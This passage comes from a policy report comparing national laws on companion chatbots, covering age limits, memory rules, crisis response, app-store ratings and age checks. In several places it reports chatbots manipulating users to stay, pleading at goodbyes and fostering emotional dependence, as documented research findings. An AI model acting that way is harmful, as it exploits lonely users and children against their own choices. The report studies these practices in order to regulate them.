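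The privacy reason is sound, but the evidence that memory increases attachment is as weak here as it was for California's limits. The rule also harms useful products such as language tutors, which teach better when they remember which verbs a pupil got wrong. The words "by default" allow memory to be switched on, and much will depend on who may do so and how easily. The safety exception means the EU avoids the worst flaw in New York's law, though companies will still have to work out how to remember a crisis while forgetting the rest.

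Article 14 also limits how chatbots reach children inside other products. A social network, video platform or game may not activate a chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy. Dreyer adds that the draft's design duties apply by default to all users. An adult such as Ines might therefore have to prove her age before Rowan would remember her.

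### Whether to set a minimum age

The draft would generally bar children under 15 from opening their own social media accounts. It sets no minimum age for chatbots. For children under 13, parents would have to enable and control access through parental tools.

This is less than the European Parliament (2025) had asked for in a non-binding November resolution, which called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, with access from 13 if parents agreed. The Commission's position is closer to a report it had commissioned. According to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), that report recommended against unsupervised access for under-13s to digital services, including AI companions, and recommended that companies have to show their products are safe for minors.

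Chatbots don't expose children to strangers, and many children use them for schoolwork. This is an argument for treating general assistants more leniently than social media. It does little to explain why a 12-year-old may have an AI best friend but not an Instagram account. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) asks for evidence to justify the difference. It presents a June YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Among those aged 11 and 12, 16% regularly used AI companions, and 14% of generative-AI users said they confided in the tools.

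The survey also gives reasons to doubt parental tools. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' estimates came to 26%. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use. Parents who don't know that their child uses a companion chatbot are unlikely to adjust its settings, although they would at least learn that the chatbot existed if a tool blocked access until they acted.

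The KIDS Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Parliament could use the negotiations to press for its age limit of 16. Outside groups also want changes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sent its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) on 7 December. The institute supports regulating companions and general chatbots together, and wants the protections to be "clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice".

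### Testing for dependence before release

Article 14 would require providers to evaluate risks before putting a chatbot on the market. Roeingh asks how anyone can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Existing research suggests some workable but incomplete methods.

The cheapest test is to have one AI system play the child. De Freitas and colleagues used a language model as the user when they counted chatbots' manipulative replies to goodbyes, and a provider could extend the method to sixty sessions with an invented 13-year-old. The provider would record how often the chatbot pleads with the child to stay, claims to need her, criticises her family or encourages her to see a friend. It could run the test overnight on every new version. Simulated children don't become attached, so the test measures the chatbot's conduct but not its effect on children. That may be enough for pleas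 to stay, because experiments with real people have already shown their effects.

A provider needs human volunteers to detect an effect on attachment. It could randomly assign them the planned character or a plainer version for at least four weeks. It would ask about distress at parting and difficulty cutting down, and let them choose whether to say goodbye at the end, as Kirk and colleagues did. It should also record how much time volunteers spend with other people before and after the trial, to distinguish harmless fondness from harm.

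Such a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, an effect as large as the one Kirk and colleagues estimate. They estimate one extra case of wanting more while liking less for every 23 users of a warm model, a difference of about 4 percentage points in a pattern that 23% of participants showed. A large developer could afford a trial of this size for a major change of character, though not for every update, and a start-up probably couldn't afford even one.

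The volunteers would also eventually have to be children, and it is hard to justify giving children a product to find out whether it makes them dependent. A cautious provider might begin with adults and drop any design that did badly. It could then admit a few older teenagers with their parents' consent and stop early if warning signs appeared. Even so, results from 17-year-olds might not hold for 10-year-olds.

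The provider would then have to decide whether its results made dependence "likely". A risk of one in 23 does not make it likely for any individual. But if a million children used the chatbot and responded as those adults did, more than 40,000 would develop the pattern. The law would be much easier to apply if regulators specified whether "likely" refers to the individual child or to users as a group, and how serious dependence must be to count.

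Because trials are short and miss rare harms, companies have to rely heavily on monitoring after release. A company might look for users whose sessions grow longer and later at night, or who repeatedly say they want to stop and then carry on. Roeingh notes that the draft exempts micro and small enterprises from this monitoring, but not from the assessment before release. This is the wrong way round for companion apps, because small companies make many of them and are the least able to predict dependence with a large trial. Detecting it in their existing users would be cheaper.

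## App stores and age checks

Many companies that make companion chatbots are small and based abroad, which makes them hard for a regulator to reach. Most still depend on Apple's App Store or Google Play to get onto people's phones. The two stores already rate apps by age and refuse to list some, and several governments now require stores to do more. These controls work only if the store knows what a chatbot does and someone knows the user's age.

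### From submission to listing

Rowan's maker must answer a questionnaire about the app's content before selling it on the iPhone. Apple converts the answers into an age rating (*Set an app age rating*), so the rating depends on what the developer discloses. In its *App Review Guidelines*, Apple tells developers to answer honestly and warns that a wrong rating could lead to an inquiry from government regulators.

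Since 16 November 2026, Apple's age-rating questionnaire has included a question on "Dating and Relationships", a new category that covers dating apps and any "virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content", according to the developer notices in Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Developers must answer it for every app by 12 January 2027, and apps in the category are rated at least 18+. According to Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*, the category includes persistent characters whether their lines are scripted or generated. The rating is 19+ in South Korea.

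Rowan belongs in the category because it tells Ines that it loves her. It would no longer belong if its maker removed the romance and sold it as a best friend. None of Apple's other rating categories covers simulated loneliness, pleas to stay or emotional dependence. A best-friend chatbot that told a child "I hate it when you go" could in principle still qualify for 4+, Apple's lowest rating, if it avoided sex, swearing and other mature subjects.

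The 2026 category is nevertheless an improvement on Apple's early approach. In 2023 Apple refused an update to BlueMail, an email app that used ChatGPT to help write messages, unless the developer raised its rating from 4+ to 17+ or added a content filter, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023). Apple was treating an email tool as a danger because of what a language model might produce. In 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, as MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025) reports. It also reminded developers to consider chatbots when answering the questionnaire, according to App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update*. The 2026 category goes further because it is based on what a chatbot does with its user.

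Apple refuses to list apps with explicit sexual material. It allows erotic dialogue that isn't explicit, but requires an 18+ rating if it is frequent. Developers must give Apple's reviewers full access to the app, for example through a demonstration account. A ten-minute conversation with Rowan is a poor test of a product designed for months of use, because the character and the reviewer have no shared history. Reviewers could start by saying goodbye, since De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells after only four exchanges.

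Rowan's most important part, its language model, runs on its maker's servers, so the company can change the character after approval without sending Apple a new version. Apple holds developers responsible for such chatbots and requires a filter for objectionable material and a way to report it. In autumn 2026 it also made clear that developers may not add functions after approval that reviewers never saw, or their apps can be removed from the store. Apple was mainly concerned with apps that secretly generate nude images of real people, but the rule presumably also covers a companion that becomes sexual after review.

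Google's rules for Android apps are looser on companions than Apple's. Google's *AI-Generated Content* covers any app in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. Developers must prevent prohibited content, such as material that facilitates child abuse, and let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. Google separately lists the kinds of app that must use its tools to block minors. Google's *Preview* (2026) of the August update to that list includes real-money gambling, dating, random chat and anonymous chat, but not AI companions. The list therefore requires dating apps to block minors, but not apps in which a chatbot acts as a romantic partner. Apple more sensibly puts both kinds of app in one category.

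### How well the stores enforce their rules

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the clearest documented case of a lenient rating. Ars Technica's *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google's rules* reported that the app stayed on Google Play with a Teen rating even though it could turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The app checked age only by asking users to confirm their birth year. Google declined to explain the rating or why it kept the app. In August 2026, Google again publicised its policies against such images in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, a post by its trust and safety director (Aquino, 2026). Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, but a store that hesitates to act on sexual images of real people seems unlikely to act on companion chatbots that plead with users to stay.

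App store age ratings work mostly through parental controls. Even a correct rating, such as Replika's 17+ in early 2023, may therefore have little effect on a phone where no parent has switched those controls on.

Public removals of companion apps, such as EchoMe's in China, tend to follow pressure from outside the stores. Apple says it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers last year, but it doesn't break the figure down by type, so it's unclear how many were companion apps.

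The stores also have more discretion than any regulator. Apple reserves the right to reject whatever it believes is "over the line" and describes the line with a judge's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". Apple can therefore act on a new kind of product faster than a legislature could. From California, it can also decide what sort of AI partner an adult in another country may install, without having to show that the partner breaks any law.

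### Laws that give stores duties

China uses app stores to enforce its rules on companion chatbots. Before listing a companion app, a store must verify that the developer has completed the required safety assessment and filing. According to Latham & Watkins, a store that discovers a violation must act, for example by refusing to list the app, issuing a warning, suspending services or removing the app. The listing check covers paperwork and doesn't require the store to test the chatbot. It still helps regulators, because they can supervise a few stores more easily than hundreds of developers.

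American state laws on app stores concern the user's age and cover all kinds of apps, including companion chatbots. Only Texas's law is confirmed to be in force. Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas* reports that the store must verify each account holder's age by a "commercially reasonable" method and link a minor's account to a parent's. The parent must approve the minor's downloads and in-app purchases. The store also sends the developer an "age signal" containing the user's age band. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) explains that developers must request these signals and use them to manage minors' access.

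The parent has to consent again if the app changes significantly. The appeals court that considered the law understands this to include any change that could influence a parent's decision to let the child keep using the app. The maker of a homework assistant would surely have to ask for consent again if it added a romantic mode. It could argue that retraining the assistant to sound warmer is not a significant change, although Kirk and colleagues found that warmth alone increased adults' attachment.

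In December 2025 a federal judge blocked Texas's App Store Accountability Act on free-speech grounds. Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) quotes the judge's comparison with a law that made every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could enter, and again before the child could buy a book. The Fifth Circuit appeals court lifted the block in late May 2026 and published its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). In its view, the law regulates commercial transactions, in which even users of free apps give their data in exchange and accept terms no child can understand, so Texas needs only a "reasonable fit" between its methods and its aim of protecting children.

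On 6 July the Supreme Court left the law in force while the lawsuits continue and gave no reasons, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). The appeals court's reasoning fits companion apps well because their users share unusually intimate data, but it fits newspaper apps less well. The law treats both alike, so the bookshop comparison may still matter in the courts' final decision.

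Similar laws take effect on 1 January 2027 in Alabama, 6 May 2027 in Utah and 1 July 2027 in Louisiana, according to Loeb & Loeb's June summary, *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). The summary lists no court order blocking any of them. Utah avoided a ruling by removing the state's power to enforce its law, and the industry group suing over it then dropped the case. Parents and children in Utah will have to enforce the law through their own lawsuits, which Louisiana's law doesn't allow. Both states let developers ask app stores to block minors from an app entirely, which would be the simplest option for Rowan's maker.

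California law instead requires operating systems to collect users' ages and developers to request the resulting signal. For companion chatbots, this may matter more than parental consent, because California's first companion chatbot law gives minors extra protection only if the company knows they are minors. Loeb & Loeb point out that the signal gives developers that knowledge.

Other countries mostly regulate app stores less directly. Australia's new duty of care covers them, but only in general terms. Apple says Brazilian regulations require the A18 rating for romantic companions, and a developer who thinks that rating is too strict can ask the justice ministry for an official one. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would place its chatbot duties on the chatbot's provider.

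Apple's control is also weaker in the EU and Japan, where developers can distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces. Apple still checks these apps, but against a shorter list of rules. It requires honest age ratings and age restrictions for chatbots, but doesn't ban explicit sexual material. An adult in Paris could therefore install a companion app that Apple rejects from the App Store.

### Ways of finding out a user's age

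Asking users to type their date of birth costs almost nothing and reveals little about them, but a child can get past the check by entering an earlier year. Apple requires apps to restrict chatbots that exceed the app's age rating, but it accepts either a verified or a "declared" age. The rule could therefore permit the kind of check that failed to keep children off Replika.

PocketGamer.biz's *Google is rolling out age verification on the Play Store* (2025) lists stronger ways for users to verify their age: showing a government identity document, taking a selfie, supplying a credit card or using a service that estimates age from email activity. Each has weaknesses. A child can use an adult's identity document unless the service also compares faces. A child can also borrow a credit card, and many adults don't have one. Estimating age from a face requires no document, but it is bound to be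 unreliable near the age limit because people look much the same just before and after they turn 18. An adult's new email account may have too little activity for an estimate.

A company can also infer a user's age from conversations with its companion chatbot. Mentions of teachers, bedtimes and exams accumulate quickly, and they can identify a child who passed the check at registration. But the method can also mistake an adult for a pupil, such as a teacher who complains every evening about marking. It also requires the company to analyse intimate conversations, including those of adults, for a purpose users may not expect.

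Any method that estimates age will mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults, and the company can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose a companion app has 950,000 adult users and 50,000 users who are minors. The error rates below are hypothetical and chosen to show the arithmetic.

| | Ordinary setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adults wrongly classed as minors | 5%, or 47,500 | 20%, or 190,000 |
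| Minors wrongly classed as adults | 10%, or 5,000 | 1%, or 500 |
| Adults' share of everyone classed as a minor | 51% | 79% |

Under the ordinary setting, the software correctly classifies 95% of adults, but just over half the people it stops are adults because adults far outnumber minors. The cautious setting stops another 4,500 minors and misclassifies another 142,500 adults, or about 32 more adults for each additional minor. This may be acceptable if adults can correct the mistake in a minute by showing a document. If one in ten of the misclassified adults can't or won't, the app turns away 19,000 adults under the cautious setting, compared with 4,750 under the ordinary one.

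### Adults in New York who have not shown their age

New York's second companion law, S9051B, will make these errors matter more from 1 January 2027. Under the law, Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, "every user gets the child's version until proven an adult".

If Ines lived in New York and had only typed in her date of birth, then from New Year's Day her chatbot, Rowan, would have to stop saying it loves her and bringing up things she told it in confidence. Brinsa notes that the law restricts the use of these confidences but doesn't forbid storing them, so the company could restore Rowan's memory once Ines proved her age. Chinese users whose characters disappeared in July had no such option. But Ines would have to identify herself to keep a relationship she may not have told anyone about.

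A dedicated companion app will probably ask everyone for proof of age, since the restrictions would remove most of its product. A general-purpose assistant could give unverified adults the restricted version, and many of them might not notice. For example, someone who uses ChatGPT for tax questions doesn't need it to say that it missed them. The limit on memory could do more harm, since the assistant would have to ignore allergies an adult mentioned in earlier conversations.

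The law doesn't apply while a user is outside the state, so a company that wants to limit the law's effect also has to know where its users are. If a woman lives in New Jersey, works in Manhattan and hasn't proved her age, her companion chatbot might be affectionate when she is at home and formal when she is at work.

Asking adults for proof of age is easiest to justify when they want sexual or romantic conversation, and much harder when they want an assistant to give an opinion about a short story. New York's long list of restricted features therefore gives more adults a reason to hand over identification.

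### Privacy, exclusion and the open web

Apple objects that the Texas law forces people to give up sensitive information "just to download an app", even one for sports scores. Apple has an interest in avoiding the work, but its objection is sound for a sports scores app. The objection is weaker for companion chatbots, because the law can't treat children who use them differently without some kind of age check.

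For those apps, an age check by the store could be better for privacy. If Ines proves her age to Apple, Rowan's maker need only learn that she is an adult. If every app runs its own check, a small company may hold a scan of her passport along with four months of her private conversations. Such companies sometimes fail, and Character.AI's user accounts are now part of its bankruptcy sale.

Parental consent is a separate problem for teenagers whose troubles are at home, because a 16-year-old who wants to talk about a violent father would need a parent's permission to download the chatbot. Texas exempts certain emergency-service apps from the consent rule, but an ordinary companion chatbot wouldn't qualify. Apple applies the Texas law only to accounts created since 4 June 2026, which limits how many teenagers it affects.

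The easiest way to get around an app-store law is to use a web browser. The Texas law doesn't cover companions that people use on a website, and Apple tells rejected developers in its guidelines that "there is always the open Internet". New York's law avoids this gap because it applies to the chatbot, however people reach it. Users can still try to disguise their location with a VPN, which makes their internet connection appear to come from somewhere else.

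Utah tried to deal with VPNs in a law on age checks for pornography sites. In September 2026 the state agreed not to enforce it until a judge ruled in a lawsuit involving Pornhub (Winslow, 2026, *Utah won't enforce VPN law pending judge's ruling in Pornhub lawsuit*). The state has since begun to enforce the age checks but not the part on VPNs, according to TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*.

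An age check that determined teenagers can evade may still be worth having. It will stop a nine-year-old who comes across a companion while browsing for games, and many parents will learn from it that the app exists. It will do much less to stop a 16-year-old who already has a favourite character and knows the web address. For that age group, the chatbot's behaviour probably matters more than the age check.

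## Where national rules differ and where they conflict

New York requires a companion chatbot to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. China requires a reminder after two hours to watch the time. A company can obey both rules by telling users every two hours that they are talking to an AI and for how long they have been doing so. Other pairs of rules are harder to reconcile, especially when one requires a company to detect something and the other requires it to delete that information.

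### When two rules conflict

Two rules differ in strictness if obeying the stricter one satisfies both. They conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. A law that allows something can't conflict with a law that forbids it. For example, China allows companions that imitate a user's late husband, but doesn't require anyone to make them.

Two laws conflict only if both apply to the same conversation and a company can't obey both while still serving the user. New York's 2026 law doesn't apply to users outside the state, and China's Measures cover only services offered to the public in China. A company can therefore usually avoid a conflict by running different versions in different places, though this costs money. If it wants a single worldwide policy, it can follow the strictest rule only if that rule also satisfies all the others.

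### The rules compared by feature

In this table, "now" means in force in December 2026, "passed" means approved but not yet in force, and "proposed" means awaiting approval. Italy shares a column with the EU because the most important rules there are EU rules.

| Feature | Italy and EU | Britain | Australia | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Now: no companion category. Proposed: companions and general chatbots alike | Now: chatbots that search the web or share users' content. Proposed: most others, for illegal content | Now: companions, under industry codes. Passed: any service generating material with AI | Now: any chatbot able to meet social needs | Now: chatbots that simulate a relationship. Passed: nearly all chatbots | Now: services with sustained emotional interaction |
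| Simulated feelings | Now: no manipulation causing significant harm. Proposed: for minors, no simulated relationship likely to create dependence | Proposed: limits for minors on undefined "intimate functionalities" | Passed: for children, no simulated intimacy that fosters dependence in place of people | Passed: reasonable measures against claims of emotion to minors | Passed: banned for minors | Now: allowed unless they induce dependence |
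| Romantic roles for adults | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed. Passed: only after an age check | Allowed unless they induce dependence |
| Persistent memory | Now: GDPR. Proposed: off by default for minors, except for safety | Now: general data law | Now: general privacy law | Passed: off by default for minors, except for safety | Passed: no use of minors' confidences after 12 hours or in a new session | Now: users can delete chats; separate consent to train on sensitive data |
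| Reminders | Now: users must know it is AI, unless obvious | No specific rule | No specific rule | Now: AI notice if users could be misled; breaks for known minors | Now: at the start and every three hours | Now: after two hours, and on signs of dependence |
| Crisis response | Proposed: risk assessment for minors | Now: duties on illegal suicide content, for covered services | Now: keep suicide and self-harm material from children | Now: detect and refer. Passed: extra duties for minors | Now: detect and refer | Now: intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact |
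| Inferring emotions | Now: notice if biometric; strict limits on health data | Now: strict limits on health data | Now: general privacy law | Now: needed to detect suicidal thoughts | Now: needed to detect suicidal thoughts | Now: needed to detect dependence and crises |

Rules on which products are covered differ only in strictness, because a company that treats every chatbot as covered also satisfies the narrower definitions. New York widened its definition within a year, while China narrowed its definition between the draft and the final text. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) supports a wider definition. It finds no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design.

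New York bans chatbots from simulating feelings with minors, while China requires them to calm users in extreme distress. These rules come closest to conflicting, but a company could obey both, because a chatbot can ask "Is there someone at home you could talk to?" without claiming to feel anything. All six places allow adult romance, so it creates no conflict. Law firm Davis Polk's summary, *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*, notes that New York's 2025 law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins, which makes it unclear when reminders are due. A company can deal with this by reminding users more often than strictly necessary.

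The serious difficulties concern memory, crisis response and the inference of emotions.

### A child who confided suicidal thoughts yesterday

Suppose that Daniel, who is 13, tells a chatbot on Tuesday evening that he has been thinking about killing himself, and the chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line. On Wednesday afternoon he starts a new conversation and asks for help with a message offering his bike to his cousin. The request looks ordinary by itself, but after Tuesday's conversation it is a possible warning sign, because people considering suicide sometimes give away things they value.

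Starting in January, the chatbot is not allowed to connect the two conversations if Daniel lives in New York. His disclosure is more than twelve hours old and comes from an earlier session, and either fact alone rules out using it. The chatbot is also not allowed to ask, unprompted, how he has been feeling, but it can help him write to his cousin.

The statute, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), expressly leaves the state's 2025 crisis law in force. The 2025 law requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company made one on Tuesday. The company can therefore obey both laws, so by the test they don't conflict, though Daniel is still less safe than he would be if the chatbot could remember.

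The 2026 law may also create a loophole in the 2025 law. According to *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, the 2025 law applies to systems that simulate a relationship by retaining information from earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. For minors, the 2026 law forbids the unprompted questions and much of the retention. A company that redesigned its chatbot for children to comply with the 2026 law could argue that the children's version was no longer a companion under the 2025 law and didn't need a crisis protocol. A court might well reject this argument, but legislators should have ruled it out.

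A careful company could do more to protect Daniel on Tuesday, such as alerting a parent or connecting him directly to a counsellor. The memory ban covers information acquired "from the user", so the chatbot could presumably also act on a warning from his mother. The ban also concerns what the chatbot does during a conversation, so an employee could arguably read Tuesday's exchange on Wednesday and ring his mother.

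California's rules fit the case better. Companies there must already use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, and the law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that simple keyword filtering won't be enough. The state's limits on memory, which begin in July 2027, will exempt information needed to keep a child safe, but the exemption only helps if the information still exists. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an "ephemeral mode" for companion chatbots that permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours, so Tuesday's warning could be deleted by Thursday night.

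New York's rule causes a conflict for a company that wants one memory policy worldwide. If the company applied that rule everywhere, its chatbot would ignore Daniel's disclosure in Sydney too. Once Australia's duty of care takes effect, the regulator there could reasonably argue that remembering a suicidal child's disclosure was a practicable precaution. To comply in both places, the company would then have to treat Daniel differently depending on where he lived.

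The EU's proposed KIDS Act limits chatbots' memory "except where necessary for safety". Roeingh shows why the exception is needed with the example of a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts the previous evening. A company could use the exception sparingly by saving only a short note of the date, what the child said and what help the chatbot offered. The next day, the chatbot could take the disclosure into account without having any record of the child's football team or quarrel with a friend.

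This works because Daniel was explicit. Another child might never mention suicide but complain of sleeplessness on Monday, describe a falling-out on Thursday and give away a guitar on Saturday. No single remark would trigger a safety note, so the company could detect the pattern only by retaining and analysing all the conversations. If that counts as "necessary for safety", the exception could permit nearly everything the rule is meant to prevent. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation similarly warns in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* that these exceptions could allow intrusive surveillance.

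The exception also doesn't settle whether the GDPR allows the company to hold the note. A record of suicidal thoughts is health data, which Article 9 protects especially strictly. One ground for using such data is to protect the life of someone legally incapable of consenting. That probably covers Daniel in Italy, where children can consent to online services' use of their data only from the age of 14. Whether it would cover a 15-year-old there is less clear. Galissaire explains that the authorities responsible for the AI Act would supervise chatbots under the KIDS Act, while data-protection authorities would still oversee the use of personal data. One authority could therefore fault a company for not keeping Daniel's disclosure, and another for storing it.

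The exception resolves most of Daniel's case, and the EU should keep it. Legislators should also state that a short safety note has a valid ground under Article 9 and specify how long a company may store the note. As drafted, the exception permits a company to remember but doesn't require it to. Any such duty would have to come from the Act's rules on assessing and reducing risk.

### An adult who is becoming dependent

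Now suppose Ines's chats with Rowan have grown from ten minutes a night to three hours, and she has twice cancelled dinner with her sister to talk to it. She isn't suicidal, and she says she is happy.

If Ines lived in Hangzhou, Rowan's maker would have to notice signs of dependence and warn her that she was talking to an AI. It wouldn't have to contact anyone else, because she isn't in crisis. In Milan, no law requires the company to look for dependence in an adult, and the GDPR makes it hard to do so, because a finding that Ines is emotionally dependent is probably data about her mental health, even if she never mentioned her health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly get the same protection as data that state it directly. In that case, publishing the name of someone's partner could disclose that person's sexual orientation.

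The company's most realistic ground for this analysis is explicit consent. It could ask Ines whether she wants Rowan's software to look for signs of dependence and tell her what it finds. She could refuse, or agree and later change her mind, in which case the company would have to stop. Her consent must also be free. If refusing meant losing Rowan, she would be under heavy pressure to agree after talking to Rowan every night for months, and greater dependence would make her agreement less free.

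These rules are opposed, but two separate services in Hangzhou and Milan could each obey the local law. The rules would conflict in practice if a company based in Berlin ran the Chinese service through a local subsidiary and handled the data in Germany. The GDPR covers data processing connected with an office in the EU, even if the users are elsewhere. It allows a company to process some data because a law requires it, but only if that law is EU law or the law of a member state. If a user in Hangzhou refused consent, Chinese law would still require the company to look for signs of dependence, but the company would have no obvious ground for doing so under European law. Its best option would be to let a separate Chinese business control the data.

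Few companies will be in that position. The more useful lesson is that much of China's protection for adults doesn't require a company to know whether a user is dependent. Rowan could stop promptly whenever anyone said goodbye, show everyone a reminder after two hours and never plead with anyone to stay. The EU could adopt these rules without weakening the GDPR. They would help Ines less if she never wanted to leave. A warning based on her own conversations might then reach her when a general reminder didn't, so Europe would be giving up some protection in return for privacy. That seems reasonable, since nobody can yet distinguish harmful dependence from fondness very well.

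### Whether countries agree about children but not adults

The comparison partly supports the idea that countries are converging on rules for children and diverging on rules for adults. All six places restrict sexual material for minors or plan to restrict it further. Lawmakers are also paying more attention to children's relationships with chatbots. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* describes the frameworks in Australia, Britain, California and New York as mostly regulating categories of content. That description fits Australia's industry codes better than its new amendment on emotional intimacy or New York's second companion law, which both concern how a chatbot relates to a child.

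But countries agree much less about friendship. For example, a chatbot might tell a 15-year-old, "I missed you today. I'm always here if you want to talk." From January this will be illegal in New York. From July, companies in California will have to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Under the EU's proposal, its legality would depend on whether the design was likely to create dependence. Australia's new rule would probably allow it unless the chatbot also encouraged dependence in place of human relationships. China would allow it in a mode for minors with suitable limits, unless regulators decided that a devoted friendship was a "virtual intimate relationship".

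Britain would probably allow it too. According to the law firm CMS, a government progress statement says chatbots should keep children from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". Mainstream chatbots would remain open to teenagers, although the government has said wider measures will follow.

Age limits are converging faster for social media than for chatbots. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* groups the EU's proposed ban on social media accounts for under-13s with the restrictions in Australia and Britain. But the same proposal would let a 12-year-old use a companion chatbot if a parent enables it.

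National rules for adult users differ, but less than they seem to. China and New York both require chatbots to remind adults that they are talking to a machine, and the EU's AI Act protects adults from seriously harmful manipulation. The main disagreement is over whether a company should be responsible for an adult's attachment to a chatbot when nothing else has gone wrong. China holds the company responsible through a general ban on inducing dependence. Just Security finds no similar American statute for adults.

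In New York, and in the EU if the KIDS Act passes, many of the restrictions for children will also apply to adults who won't prove their age. If the Act passes and Ines won't prove hers, she might find Rowan more restrained in Milan than in Hangzhou, even though China has the stricter policy on adult dependence.

### The case for and against protecting adults from attachment

According to Asia Times, the American approach assumes that informed users can make their own choices. Ines knows that Rowan is software, enjoys its company and isn't hurting anyone. Governments let adults drink, climb dangerous mountains and stay in love with people who treat them badly. If a government may correct her attachment because a wiser person wouldn't have formed it, it could interfere with many private relationships.

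The best reply is that some of what a companion does works against Ines's choices. De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative farewells keep people talking after they have tried to leave. A rule that lets Ines go when she says goodbye protects her autonomy, but this reply doesn't justify much beyond that. If she thinks it over and still wants to talk to Rowan every night, the argument from autonomy supports her choice.

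A stronger reason for going further is that companies can exploit lonely people. Rowan's maker writes the character's lines, holds everything Ines has confided and sets the price of continuing. No human partner has that much control over a relationship. The financial incentive is also large. Industry estimates cited by Just Security put China's market for intelligent companions at 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in 2025. Many legal systems already scrutinise gifts from patients to their carers or from clients to their lawyers, because trust and dependence make people easy to exploit.

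Still, a business can profit from someone's need and treat them well, as most therapists do. Asia Times mentions a 2025 study of Chinese companion users in which frequent use reduced loneliness and improved wellbeing. It also increased dependence, but not enough to cancel out the benefits. If that is right, dependence alone doesn't show that a company has wronged anyone. Regulators should look for companies that take unfair advantage of users, for example with a character that acts distressed when a subscription is about to lapse. They should also require companies to give long notice before withdrawing a companion, because a ban on causing attachment comes too late to help people who are already attached.

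China's approach also reflects a concern for people other than the user. Asia Times describes a 75-year-old man in China who sought a divorce because of his attachment to an AI avatar. It interprets the Chinese rules as a message that China will not allow such systems to replace human bonds or destabilise social order. This concern can be justified without appealing to marriage or birth rates, because lonely people need other people to be available. If a lonely person's neighbours spend their evenings with chatbots, she has fewer people to meet, even if she never uses one herself.

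That is a real loss, but nobody has a right to a neighbour's company or a husband's love. A government that restricted chatbots to preserve marriages could use the same reasoning to restrict divorce, or friendships it disapproved of. It would also need better evidence that chatbots take the place of people, since the year-long surveys found at most small effects. Even China doesn't take the argument that far, since it still lets adults have virtual partners. If later studies found that companions were greatly reducing people's social contact, the case for limiting how companies design them would be stronger. Governments could also address that problem by making it easier to meet other people, which wouldn't require them to judge whom or what an adult may love.

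## How companies set one character for many countries

A chatbot's character comes from several parts of the product, so Rowan's maker can change some of them for one country or age group and leave the others alone. This means it doesn't need to build a new personality for each legislature's rules, which it couldn't do anyway.

### Where the character is set

Developers shape a model's general habits, such as how warm it sounds and how readily it agrees, by training it on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its answers. The company then gives the model a role through standing instructions, a text it places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Rowan's instructions describe a devoted partner. In July 2025, xAI added an anime-style companion called Ani to its chatbot Grok. Ani's instructions, which soon became public, were to play a jealous girlfriend.

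Memory settings control which notes from earlier conversations reach the model. Output filters are separate programs that check a reply before the user sees it. The app shows notices such as "You are talking to an AI" regardless of what the model writes. Access rules determine who may use the product and which version they get.

Luka described most of these layers when it answered the Garante's questions about Replika in May 2023. It had trained its models to avoid inappropriate replies and built filters to detect words and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder. When a filter detected any, Replika would change the subject or offer self-help resources. Luka had also put romance behind a paywall and switched off explicit sexual content for new users.

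| Layer | What it controls in Rowan | How easily it varies by country or age |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Habitual warmth, flattery and reaction to a goodbye | With difficulty, since each version needs its own training and tests |
| Standing instructions | Rowan's role as a partner and the feelings it may claim | Easily, but the model may not follow them |
| Memory | Whether Rowan can mention Ines's old boss | Easily |
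| Output filters | Which replies the app blocks or replaces | Easily, though each language needs its own tests |
| Notices | Reminders that Rowan is an AI, and prompts to take a break | Very easily |
| Access rules | Who gets the romantic version | Easily, if the company knows the user's age and location |

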